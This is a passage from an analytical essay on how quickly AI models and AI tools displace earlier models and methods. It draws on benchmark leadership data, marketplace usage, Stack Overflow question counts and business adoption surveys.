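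Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that a significant decline remained after they excluded the same entries. They pointed out that their critics' regression, designed to correct for the problem, also showed a significant decline, and that the critics' database contained nearly three times as many papers without references as the original data. The reply makes it hard to argue that the whole decline is an error, but it doesn't show that the original percentages were right, since a statistically significant decline in a sample of millions can be much smaller than 90%.

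The two sides disagree less about the speed of displacement than it seems, because neither finds an increase. One finds that new work displaces its predecessors substantially less often than before, and the other finds little change. However, citations are a distant proxy for products in use. A newly patented technology can replace an older one in factories while later inventors still cite the older patents.

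### A century of changing occupations

If technologies had been replacing one another ever faster across the economy, the effect would probably show up in people's jobs. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, looked for it in American census and survey data going back to 1880. They sorted workers into 20 occupational groups and measured "churn" by adding up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4.

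The mix of jobs changed fastest between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points in those three decades, and transport's share fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. The slowest change on record came between 1990 and 2017, even though personal computers, the web and smartphones spread quickly by historical standards during that period. Evidently, people can adopt a technology quickly without the kinds of work they do changing quickly.

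Churn rose after 2019. Deming and colleagues found that churn between 2010 and 2019 was among the lowest, but churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% to 5.7% of employment between 2013 and 2023, while online shopping more than doubled its share of retail. Jobs in science, engineering and computing grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.

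Large language models can't explain much of this, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Deming and colleagues suspect that older predictive AI, which retailers use to recommend products and manage stock, contributed to the loss of sales jobs. They leave open whether the wider rise is an early effect of technology or a temporary result of the pandemic. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the newest figures cover 12 or 14 years, which gives shares more time to change than the ten years that most of the earlier figures cover.

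Churn can miss changes in technology that happen within an occupation. A secretary who replaced a typewriter with a word processor in 1985 stayed in the same occupation, so that displacement added nothing to the index. Immigration, schooling and women's entry into paid work can also move the index even if technology stands still. The earliest figures are less reliable too. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) linked patents to occupations over almost two centuries and got inconsistent results for 1880 to 1920, when definitions of occupations changed in ways the census categories don't capture properly. The mid-century peak came later, so the evidence for the long slowdown after 1970 doesn't depend on those early figures.

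### The baseline for each type of technology

No single historical speed can serve as the standard for AI. The table gives the baseline that survives for each type of change.

| Type of change | Pace before large AI models | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial materials and processes | Takeover in about 8 to 58 years | None visible |
| Energy and electric vehicles | Arrival 23 to 56 years after invention | Slower than digital technologies of similar age |
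| Computers and digital networks | Arrival 2 to 15 years after invention | Faster, but short records exaggerate it |
| Desktop computer models | Maker's withdrawal, not end of use | No shortening from 1974 to 1992 |
| Mix of occupations in the US | Most change from 1940 to 1970 | Slower until about 2019, then a rise |

The choice of earlier technology to compare with AI matters because software needs no new furnaces or railway lines. An AI tool that spread faster than synthetic rubber would not, on that basis alone, show that displacement has sped up. Digital cameras, which all but ended sales of film cameras within about six years, are a fairer comparison. An AI product that took over its market as quickly would have a precedent from before large AI models, even though six years is shorter than any of Fisher and Pry's takeover times.

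None of these studies measured how long companies used to keep business software before replacing it, which is the comparison many claims about AI need most. Without that figure, nobody can say whether a firm that replaces its document-search system with a language model after five years has moved unusually fast.

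## How fast AI models replace one another

The replacement of AI models is better documented than that of office software. Developers and independent testers publish release dates and scores, and one large marketplace publishes how much its customers use each model. A leading model now loses the top score within weeks, but programmers keep using it for months and some scientists for years.

### Who holds the best score

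GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, starting with its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Later leaders held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks, The Decoder reported.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern using a different composite score, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From around April 2024, other companies briefly took the lead by small margins. Then o1 raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had over GPT-3.5 Turbo, and later reasoning models added smaller gains. So GPT-4's long lead was not specific to the ECI. But OpenAI made both of the models that led for a year, and it had few close rivals at the time.

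Leading models may be replaced sooner both because progress is faster and because each new leader improves on the last by less. ECI scores allow a rough estimate of each effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led in June 2024, scores 130. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. The frontier therefore rose by 15.5 points a year, and with seven or eight new leaders a year, each beat the last by about two points on average. For comparison, we can assume that the frontier previously rose once a year by six points, Epoch AI's annual estimate for non-reasoning models. Under that assumption, faster progress in six-point steps would have cut a leader's stay from 52 weeks to about 20. Smaller steps would account for the rest of the drop, from 20 weeks to seven.

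On these assumptions, faster progress shortened the stay by a factor of 2.6 and smaller steps shortened it by a factor of 2.9. The split is approximate because the starting point is one model's lead, but it does mean that capability progress sped up by much less than sevenfold, even though the stay fell from a year to seven weeks.

We would expect smaller steps when several companies are close to the frontier and each releases a model every few months. The number of companies seems to matter less than how close they are. Demirer and colleagues counted ten makers of closed models (models that customers can use but not download) on one marketplace in April 2025 and still ten in December.

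Noise probably adds some changes of leader too. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when results for other models come in, even if nobody has retested it. A model needs only four benchmark results to receive a score, and developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Claude Fable 5's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was well inside its margin of error of about three points, so the two may have been equally capable. A six-point rise is harder to explain by noise, and it takes a little under five months at the frontier's pace of 15.5 points a year. That is a better guide than seven weeks to how long a clear advantage lasts.

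### How long scientists use a model

Trišović's study covers models released between 2019 and 2023. Most of the 108,514 papers in it mention a model only as background. To find the papers that used one, Trišović gave GPT-4.1-mini each citation with the surrounding text and prompted it to answer, as if it were the paper's author, whether the author had only referred to the model, had run it, or had trained it further. Running and further training counted as use, but using a model for help with writing did not. This left 22,504 papers.

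When Trišović checked the classifier against sentences labelled by hand, it wrongly counted 6% of background mentions as use and found only 58% of real uses. The missed uses make the counts too low, but they don't change when the peak occurs if the classifier misses the same proportion every year.

With each later year of release, models' time to peak use fell by 27% and their lifespan by 23%. The table gives the results by year. The last two columns are calculated from Trišović's fitted curves. The final column gives the change in use between a model's second and third calendar years, as a percentage of its peak use.

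| Year of release | Models | Years observed | Age at peak (years) | Date of peak | Change from second to third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 | Start of 2023 | +23% |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 | Spring 2023 | +23% |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 | Late 2023 | +27% |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 | Start of 2024 | +1% |
| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 | Mid-2024 | −42% |

Right-censoring could make time to peak appear to shorten more than it did. Trišović's records stop at the end of 2025, so a model from 2023 has only three yearly figures and can't show a peak at age four. Trišović therefore advises caution about the 2023 group. Without that group, time to peak still shortened by 23.5% a year.

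With only three yearly figures, a model can also appear to be past its peak while its use is still rising. Trišović fits a curve to each model's use and counts the model as past its peak if the top of the curve comes before the last observation. Suppose 20 papers used a model in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 120 in 2025. Its use rose every year, but the curve through those three points peaks about two months before the last one, so the method would count the model as past its peak. Trišović classified 19 of the 21 models from 2023 as past their peak and only one as still rising, and some of the 19 could have been misclassified in this way.

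The last column of the table avoids both difficulties by comparing every group at the same ages. Between their second and third years, models from 2019 to 2021 were still gaining users, models from 2022 were level, and those from 2023 lost about two-fifths of their peak use. A short record can hide a later peak, but it can't make use appear to fall when it is rising.

The 2023 models very probably lost users at a younger age than their predecessors. The database might have been missing some papers from late 2025 when Trišović took the data in February 2026, but it would have had to miss nearly half of that year's papers to explain the whole fall. Every model's use should then have seemed to collapse in 2025, but RoBERTa Large and GPT-2, both from 2019, were still at 79% and 78% of their peaks.

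It is less clear that lifespans are shrinking steadily. The groups were released over four years, but their peaks all fall within about 18 months, between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. A single wave of much better models could produce this pattern. Suppose every model would normally gain users for five years, but far better models draw users away from all the others at the start of 2024. A model released at the start of 2020 would then peak after four years, one from the start of 2021 after three, and one from the start of 2022 after two. Time to peak would seem to fall by a year with each year of release, but a single event would have caused the whole decline, and models released after it could last as long as before.

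Trišović's robustness checks don't show whether the shortening came from a single wave or a steady trend, because all the samples cover the same calendar years. The shortening remained when Trišović controlled for model size (30% a year), when the threshold for lifespan varied from 30% to 70% of the peak, and among both open models and models from industry. Trišović says the data don't identify the mechanism, which could be substitution or a change in the mix of models or in measurement. Models from 2024 and 2025 would test whether the trend is steady. If the 27% rate holds, models from 2025 should reach their peak in scientific papers at about ten months.

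Few of the models in the study are the kind that most people pay for. Of the 55 models that Trišović sorted by type, 53 were open, and the most recent came out in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Use of some older models has also declined slowly. Of the 26 models from before 2022 whose peak had passed, nine were still above half of their peak use in 2025. Their lifespans had not ended, so Trišović's figures for them depend on use continuing to fall along the fitted curve.

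### Where a new model gets its users

Citations can show that a model is losing users, but not where those users went. Sales data from OpenRouter give a better indication. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models through the same connection, so changing models takes little effort and displacement should be quick. Demirer and colleagues collected daily counts of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model processed, and compared the 20 days before each of six major releases in 2025 with the 20 days after. For each release, they tracked the five most popular models at the time.

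| New model | Maker | Effect on other popular models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | No clear loss; total use grew |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Few visible losses |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off, with no sudden drop |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept many users |
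| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | Rivals stayed on their existing trends |

Only Anthropic's two releases clearly and immediately replaced another model, and both times that model was Anthropic's own. Anthropic charged nearly the same price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet and marketed the newer models for the same work, so customers had little reason to keep the old one, though many kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share of the market within a week, helped by low prices and by a popular coding program that offered it free, but Demirer and colleagues conclude that it mostly added new use.

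But twenty days is a short window in such a fast-growing market. Suppose a rival processes 100 billion tokens a day before and after a release, but would have reached 130 billion without it. The new model would have taken 30 billion tokens a day from the rival, even though the rival's use never fell. The levelling-off after Gemini 2.5 Pro might be an example. Demirer and colleagues also had no experiment in which some customers could use the new model and others couldn't, so they had to assume that nothing else changed demand around the time of each release.

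A sharper displacement occurred on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The share of firms using the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply. Azure's main closed models at the time came from OpenAI, so this too may have been a company replacing its own products.

The leading models on OpenRouter changed almost completely during 2025. None of the ten most popular models in December had been released as of February. They accounted for about 30% of use in September and around 60% in December. Developers' shares also shifted. Anthropic's peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI then began to catch up with both.

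Market growth can explain why these figures seem to contradict the finding that most releases took little from rivals. If a market triples and an old model keeps all its users, its share still falls by two-thirds. Shares measure displacement well when two technologies compete for a fairly stable amount of work, but on OpenRouter, falling shares partly reflect new work that the old models never did.

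Customers also vary in how soon they switch to the newest model. Programmers on OpenRouter moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, almost as soon as each came out. People using models for trivia or marketing had not all moved to the latest version of their preferred model by the end of 2025. When usage is ranked by model capability, even the model at the 90th percentile scored about 0.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best available scored more than 0.7. A new leading model therefore has no immediate effect on much of the market.

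*Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin's earlier analysis of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks. Customers who are ready to switch evidently do so at once, while others can stay with their old model for a long time. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop where Fradkin presented the later results, calls this loyalty surprising because OpenRouter makes switching easy. It suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than it seems to, that developers may have built their software around one model, or that the models may be good at different things.

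Many customers pay for more than one AI provider. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on the payments of more than 70,000 businesses, found that 52% of those using Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Anthropic's adoption among American businesses rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July 2026 and passed OpenAI's. Because so many businesses use both, a large part of that rise could have come from firms that kept paying OpenAI.

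In the Azure data, the share of firms using several models in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to half in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining use as experimentation. The date when a firm moves most of its work to a new model is therefore more useful for measuring displacement than the date when it first tries a new model or cancels an old one.

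OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. Large firms with long approval procedures probably switch models more slowly, so turnover on OpenRouter is likely near the fast end of the range for businesses in general.

### Attention to open models

*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) reports shorter periods on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The study covers 1.12 million models and every public comment and proposed change on their pages between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any such activity, and it lasted 43 days on average. Activity usually jumped soon after release, fell sharply within about 50 days and then stayed low or stopped.

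Choksi and colleagues describe the communities around these models as nomadic. People interested in running models on Apple computers, for example, gathered around one new release, then left it for the next. The most popular models lost activity most consistently, whereas popular open-source software projects tend to keep their communities. Programmers can keep improving software together, but outsiders can do little to a finished model except correct its documentation. Its makers also have more reason to train a new model than to update the old one.

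The 43-day average doesn't measure how long people use a model. Many of the comments came from people having trouble getting a model to run, and someone who solves the problem in the first week may use the model every day for two years without commenting again. Models released late in 2024 also had little time to show a long period of activity. The average doesn't show whether the pace changed, because Choksi and colleagues didn't report it separately for each year of release. However, attention per model didn't fall as the number of new models rose about fifteenfold. The average model received 2.61 comments in the first three months of the data and 2.75 in the last three.

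### Cheaper models that catch up

A model can also lose users to one that is no better but costs much less. The most likely replacements are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so there is no sign that the gap is shrinking.

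Individual open-weight models vary around the average delay behind closed models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On tasks of increasing length, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a delay of 4.4 months. The delay is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

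Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones, whose questions were secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions it has seen, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide for a user with a new problem.

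Even a four-month delay is longer than the median of seven weeks that a model stays at the top, so the typical leading model loses its place to another closed model well before an open one matches it. However, Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores.

Not all customers have switched to cheaper open models. Open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as Grok Code Fast 1 and other closed models from xAI became popular. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, and that customers may worry about privacy or want better support. Price isn't decisive even among companies that rent out the same open model. A company that charges 1% less for it has only about 1.1% more use.

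The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen very fast. According to Demirer and colleagues, the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, which means it halved about every two and a half months.

Most of this fall came from new models, since makers of closed models rarely cut the price of an existing one. Closed models changed price in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open models, and most kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, even as competing models became cheaper. A company still paying the launch price for a GPT-4-class model could in principle do the same work for a thousandth of the cost.

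Customers have spent the savings on better models. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 stayed at around $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the median capability of the models they used rose from 0.3 to 0.44 on the Artificial Analysis index. The thousandfold fall is in the price of the cheapest adequate model, which doesn't mean that customers switched models a thousand times faster or that most of them switched to the cheapest one.

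### When makers withdraw a model

Customers can ignore a better or cheaper model, but they can't keep using a closed model after its maker withdraws it. OpenRouter had offered a total of 651 models by December 2025, and Demirer and colleagues note that makers had withdrawn fewer of them than one might expect.

A fall in a model's use is harder to interpret when the company has withdrawn the model. If a company launches a new model and closes the old one in the same week, the usage data will show a one-for-one replacement, whether or not customers wanted to move. Demirer and colleagues name this as a risk to their method. Customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet arrived, which is good evidence that they had a choice in that case.

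Nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Trišović points out that researchers can run an archived open model indefinitely, while the maker of a closed one can retire it on a commercial timetable. This is one reason GPT-2 still had more than three-quarters of its peak use in 2025, six years after its release. A closed model of the same age might have no users left simply because its maker had shut it down, so we could learn little from its retirement date about when people would have left by choice.

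## How fast AI replaces older tools and methods

A programmer who switches from one language model to another has usually already given up an older way of working. How quickly people give up older methods is hard to measure because few records show which tool they used before. One of the best records comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the number of new questions since 2008, taken from the site's own database.

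### Questions on Stack Overflow

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so 2022 is the last year that it hardly affected.

| Year | New questions | Compared with the 2022 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 139% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 100% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 59% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 30% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 8% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | 1.6% |

If programmers had as many questions each year as in 2022 and asked AI all the ones they no longer asked elsewhere, AI's share would have been 41% in 2023 and 92% in 2025. The ratio of AI's share to that of older methods would have risen 16-fold in two years. Fisher and Pry's formula then gives a takeover time of 3.2 years, with the halfway point in autumn 2023. That would be faster than any of the industrial substitutions they studied, or than the switch from film to digital cameras.

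The site was already shrinking before ChatGPT, and many programmers blamed its moderators. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or downvoted without explanation. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If that decline had continued without AI, AI would have taken 30% of the remaining questions in 2023 and 87% in 2025. On this assumption, the takeover time barely changes, at 3.3 years, and the halfway point moves to early 2024. Because 2020 was a pandemic high, the 15% rate probably overstates the decline from other causes.

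The kinds of questions that disappeared also point to AI as a cause. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, sorted a sample of Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the sample before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Early chatbots were best at answering easy questions, so we would expect those to decline first.

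Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists", but the number of advanced questions can fall sharply even while their share of a collapsing total rises. If the study's percentages held across the whole site, basic questions dropped from about 37,000 a month in 2022 to about 220 in December 2025, while advanced questions declined later but still fell by about nine-tenths, from about 17,000 to 1,800. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, questions that combined topics in unprecedented ways rose by about 1,672 a month after ChatGPT's debut, in data that end in 2023. These questions have since declined too, because the entire site received only 1,442 questions in July 2026, fewer than that earlier increase.

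Han and colleagues also report that the loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of material for AI to learn from, but the evidence for this is weaker. Compared with the trend before ChatGPT, the share of basic questions fell by an extra 0.13 percentage points a week in well-documented topics and 0.11 in obscure ones. The extra fall in obscure topics was not statistically significant, but there are very few questions on them, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

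But Stack Overflow is one website, and a single product can lose users much faster than a whole category. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, examined the wider habit of asking strangers for advice online. They compared 26 Reddit communities for practical advice, on matters such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is a poor substitute. Posts in the advice communities rose 5.1% relative to the hobby ones in the winter and spring after ChatGPT's release, compared with the same six months a year earlier. The margin of error excludes any fall greater than 3.4%.

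Repeating the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, often produced apparent effects as large as those in published studies. For example, posts to communities for idle curiosity fell 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years. This is a good reason to distrust small before-and-after changes, including other researchers' estimates of 14% and 25% for Stack Overflow, but it can't explain a fall of 99%. The main Reddit comparison stops in May 2023, when many people had yet to try a chatbot, so it doesn't rule out a later decline.

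The Stack Overflow figures count only new questions. The site still holds about 24 million old ones, and its readership may have fallen much less than posting has. AI has displaced the site as a place to ask, but programmers and AI models trained on its archive may keep using the answers.

### Searches that no longer lead to a website

Since 2024, Google has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. People who read them still search on Google, but the summaries displace visits to publishers' websites.

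PPC Land describes a randomized experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users. When Google showed an AI summary, clicks to outside websites fell by 39.8%, and participants rated their searches no better. The marketing firm Ahrefs found a larger difference of 58% for top-ranking pages, but it compared searches that had summaries with searches that didn't. Google may show summaries mostly for simple factual questions, which people can often answer without opening a page. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the 39.8% figure is more reliable.

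Total traffic to publishers has fallen less than clicks from searches that show AI summaries. The advertising company Teads reported declines of 10% to 15% in page views across its publishers in the third quarter of 2025. The two results are compatible. If Google showed summaries on a third of searches and each summary cut clicks by 40%, clicks from search would fall by about 13%. But paywalls, changes to Google's ranking and falling traffic from social media also affect page views, and no one has separated these causes in the Teads figures.

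We can't calculate a takeover time without yearly data on the share of searches that ended in a summary. The summaries also depend on the pages they keep people from visiting, so they could damage their own supply of information. Google replies that the remaining clicks come from more interested readers, which, if true, would reduce publishers' losses but not reverse them.

### Old methods that stay in use

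Language models of the BERT type, which Google introduced in 2018, need extra training on labelled examples for each task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. A general model can do the same job from a written instruction. Yet scientists were still making heavy use of RoBERTa Large, a close relative of BERT, in 2025. A small model that already works is cheap to run on millions of documents, and its answers stay the same from year to year. The share of all text sorting done by BERT-type models has probably fallen further than their use in science suggests, because general models brought in many new users, but there are no figures from which to estimate a takeover time.

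Weather forecasting shows why a better technology may still depend on an older one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The AI model was trained on decades of past weather reconstructed by physics-based software, and it starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. Forecasters could switch entirely to AI for predictions and still need the physics-based system for that estimate.

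Business software may be an early case of replacement. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 32% said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Such a nearly direct measure of displacement is rare. However, it counts a company that skips one add-on the same as one that replaces its whole accounting system, and a company can decline to buy new software without giving up any it already uses.

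### How many firms and workers use AI

Surveys of the whole economy give very different figures for AI use, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A US business used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Gallup | A US employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | A US employee uses AI at work daily | 16% |
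| Ramp | A US business on Ramp's payment platform paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Atlanta Fed | Share of US workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure comes from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the worker figures from *Artificial Intelligence* (Gallup), and the Ramp figure from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the Atlanta Fed estimate, from November 2025, and explains most of the gap between that estimate and the Census figure. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. In a town with 99 one-person shops that don't use AI and one factory where 40 of the 297 workers do, adoption would be 1% of firms, 10%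 of workers, or 75% of workers if we count everyone whose employer uses AI.

The Census series is the best one for measuring speed, but its question changed in November 2025. Before then, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 under the old question, then jumped to about 18% under the new one. Joining the two series would make AI use appear to have nearly doubled within weeks.

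Each part of the series can still be used separately. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve and every firm eventually adopts, the growth under the old question implies that adoption would take about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms. The rise from 18% to 25% between the end of 2025 and late 2026 implies about ten years. These estimates are rough, and starting at 17% instead of 18% would reduce the second to about eight years, but they show no clear acceleration. They also measure only adoption, and displacement could take longer.

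The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the U.S. Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The newest results may therefore not be fully comparable with those from earlier in the year.

Most users have not made AI a large part of their work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share whose organisations were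 extending AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

AI can replace older tools even when profits stay flat. If two competing law firms switch to a cheaper research tool and pass the savings to clients, they stop using the old one and neither firm's profit changes. But if AI were rapidly replacing older methods across most firms, we would expect far more executives to have noticed some effect on productivity.

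### The comparison with computers and the internet

The most quoted evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast is a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three. AI has stayed ahead in later figures, with generative AI reaching close to 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Allen reports that in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 31% in November 2024 to 41% a year later.

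Such comparisons depend on the starting date. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI offered its GPT-3 language model to developers, would make AI about four years old in August 2024 instead of two. AI's share would still be higher than the internet's 20% after two years, but a fair comparison would use the internet's share after four.

People took up ChatGPT faster than personal computers or the internet largely because it cost less to try. A family that wanted a personal computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and one that wanted the internet in 1996 usually needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices that people already owned. The Decoder suggests that existing digital infrastructure and greater familiarity with technology probably explain the faster uptake. Much of the slower uptake of computers and the internet therefore came from the time people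 took to buy equipment.

Trying a free chatbot shows less commitment than buying an early home computer did. Someone who spent a month's wages on a computer in 1984 probably meant to use it often, whereas someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts as a user of generative AI. Frequent use is much less common than the headline figures suggest. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI daily in November 2025, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily while about half didn't use them at all.

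AI has probably reached its first users faster than computers or the internet did, but a free website or phone app would be a better comparison, since it also needs no new equipment. How fast people will give up older tools can't be inferred from the speed of this early uptake, because it depends on the effort and expense of switching, which are often small for an individual and large for an organisation.

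### Why organisations switch slowly

A programmer can stop using Stack Overflow in an afternoon without anyone's approval, but a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions must first adapt a model to its own data, connect it to its systems and test it. MIT FutureTech describes work by Danial Lashkari, Wensu Li, Neil Thompson and Christina Qiu, who argue that such fixed costs slow automation. A firm may keep people on a task even when AI does each instance more cheaply, because the firm does the task too few times to recover the initial cost.

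If F is the fixed cost, h the cost of having a person handle one enquiry and a the cost of having AI handle it, the firm breaks even after

n = F / (h − a)

enquiries. Suppose setting up the chatbot costs $200,000, a human answer costs $5 and an AI answer costs 50 cents. The bank breaks even after about 44,400 enquiries. A large bank with 200,000 enquiries a year gets there in under three months, but a small one with 10,000 needs almost four and a half years.

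Cheaper models hardly help the small bank. If the cost of an AI answer falls tenfold, from 50 cents to 5 cents, the break-even point drops only from 44,400 enquiries to 40,400, because the bank was already saving $4.50 of the $5 per enquiry. Halving the fixed cost would halve the break-even point. This is one reason the price of AI can fall sharply without a similarly large change in how many firms replace older methods.

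Rapid turnover among AI models can slow the replacement of older tools. A small bank that saves $45,000 a year by using a chatbot would never recover its investment if the supplier withdrew the model every year and testing each successor cost $50,000.

The pattern of adoption fits this argument. According to Willison's analysis of Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine. But Allen points out that a large firm is more likely to report using AI simply because it has more people and activities that might involve it. Firms with one to four employees also had a slightly higher rate, 23.3%, than those with five to nine. The smallest firms may be avoiding the fixed cost altogether, since a sole trader can subscribe to a chatbot without connecting it to anything. Running costs can also be an obstacle, and about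 20% of McKinsey's respondents said these had limited their use of AI.

Regulation may also slow displacement. Han and colleagues note that software engineering, unlike medicine and law, has no licensing system to slow the changes AI brings, so Stack Overflow's collapse may be a poor guide to those professions. Yet finance is heavily regulated and has adopted AI faster than most industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use of 33.9% in finance and insurance in early May, compared with 19.8% nationally. Regulation evidently doesn't keep AI out of an industry, but it may still limit which tasks AI takes over. For example, rules might allow a bank to draft letters with AI but require a person to approve loans. Adoption rates don't show whether regulation has this effect.

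The slowest step may be reorganising the work. Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. An analyst may write a report in two hours instead of six, but the decision it informs won't come sooner if the committee still meets once a month. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the organisations that gained most from AI, which employed 6% of respondents, tended to redesign the work around it. Those organisations may also be better managed, so the redesign might not have caused the whole gain.

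### Will agents make diffusion faster?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread at roughly the speed of earlier general technologies, because there is a limit to how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They argue that better models speed up invention but not these changes, and that the need for safety further slows the most consequential uses. They would expect wide but shallow use in the early years, which is what the surveys show. The executives' average of 1.5 hours a week is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and growth in the Census figures still implies that AI will take most of a decade to spread through American firms.

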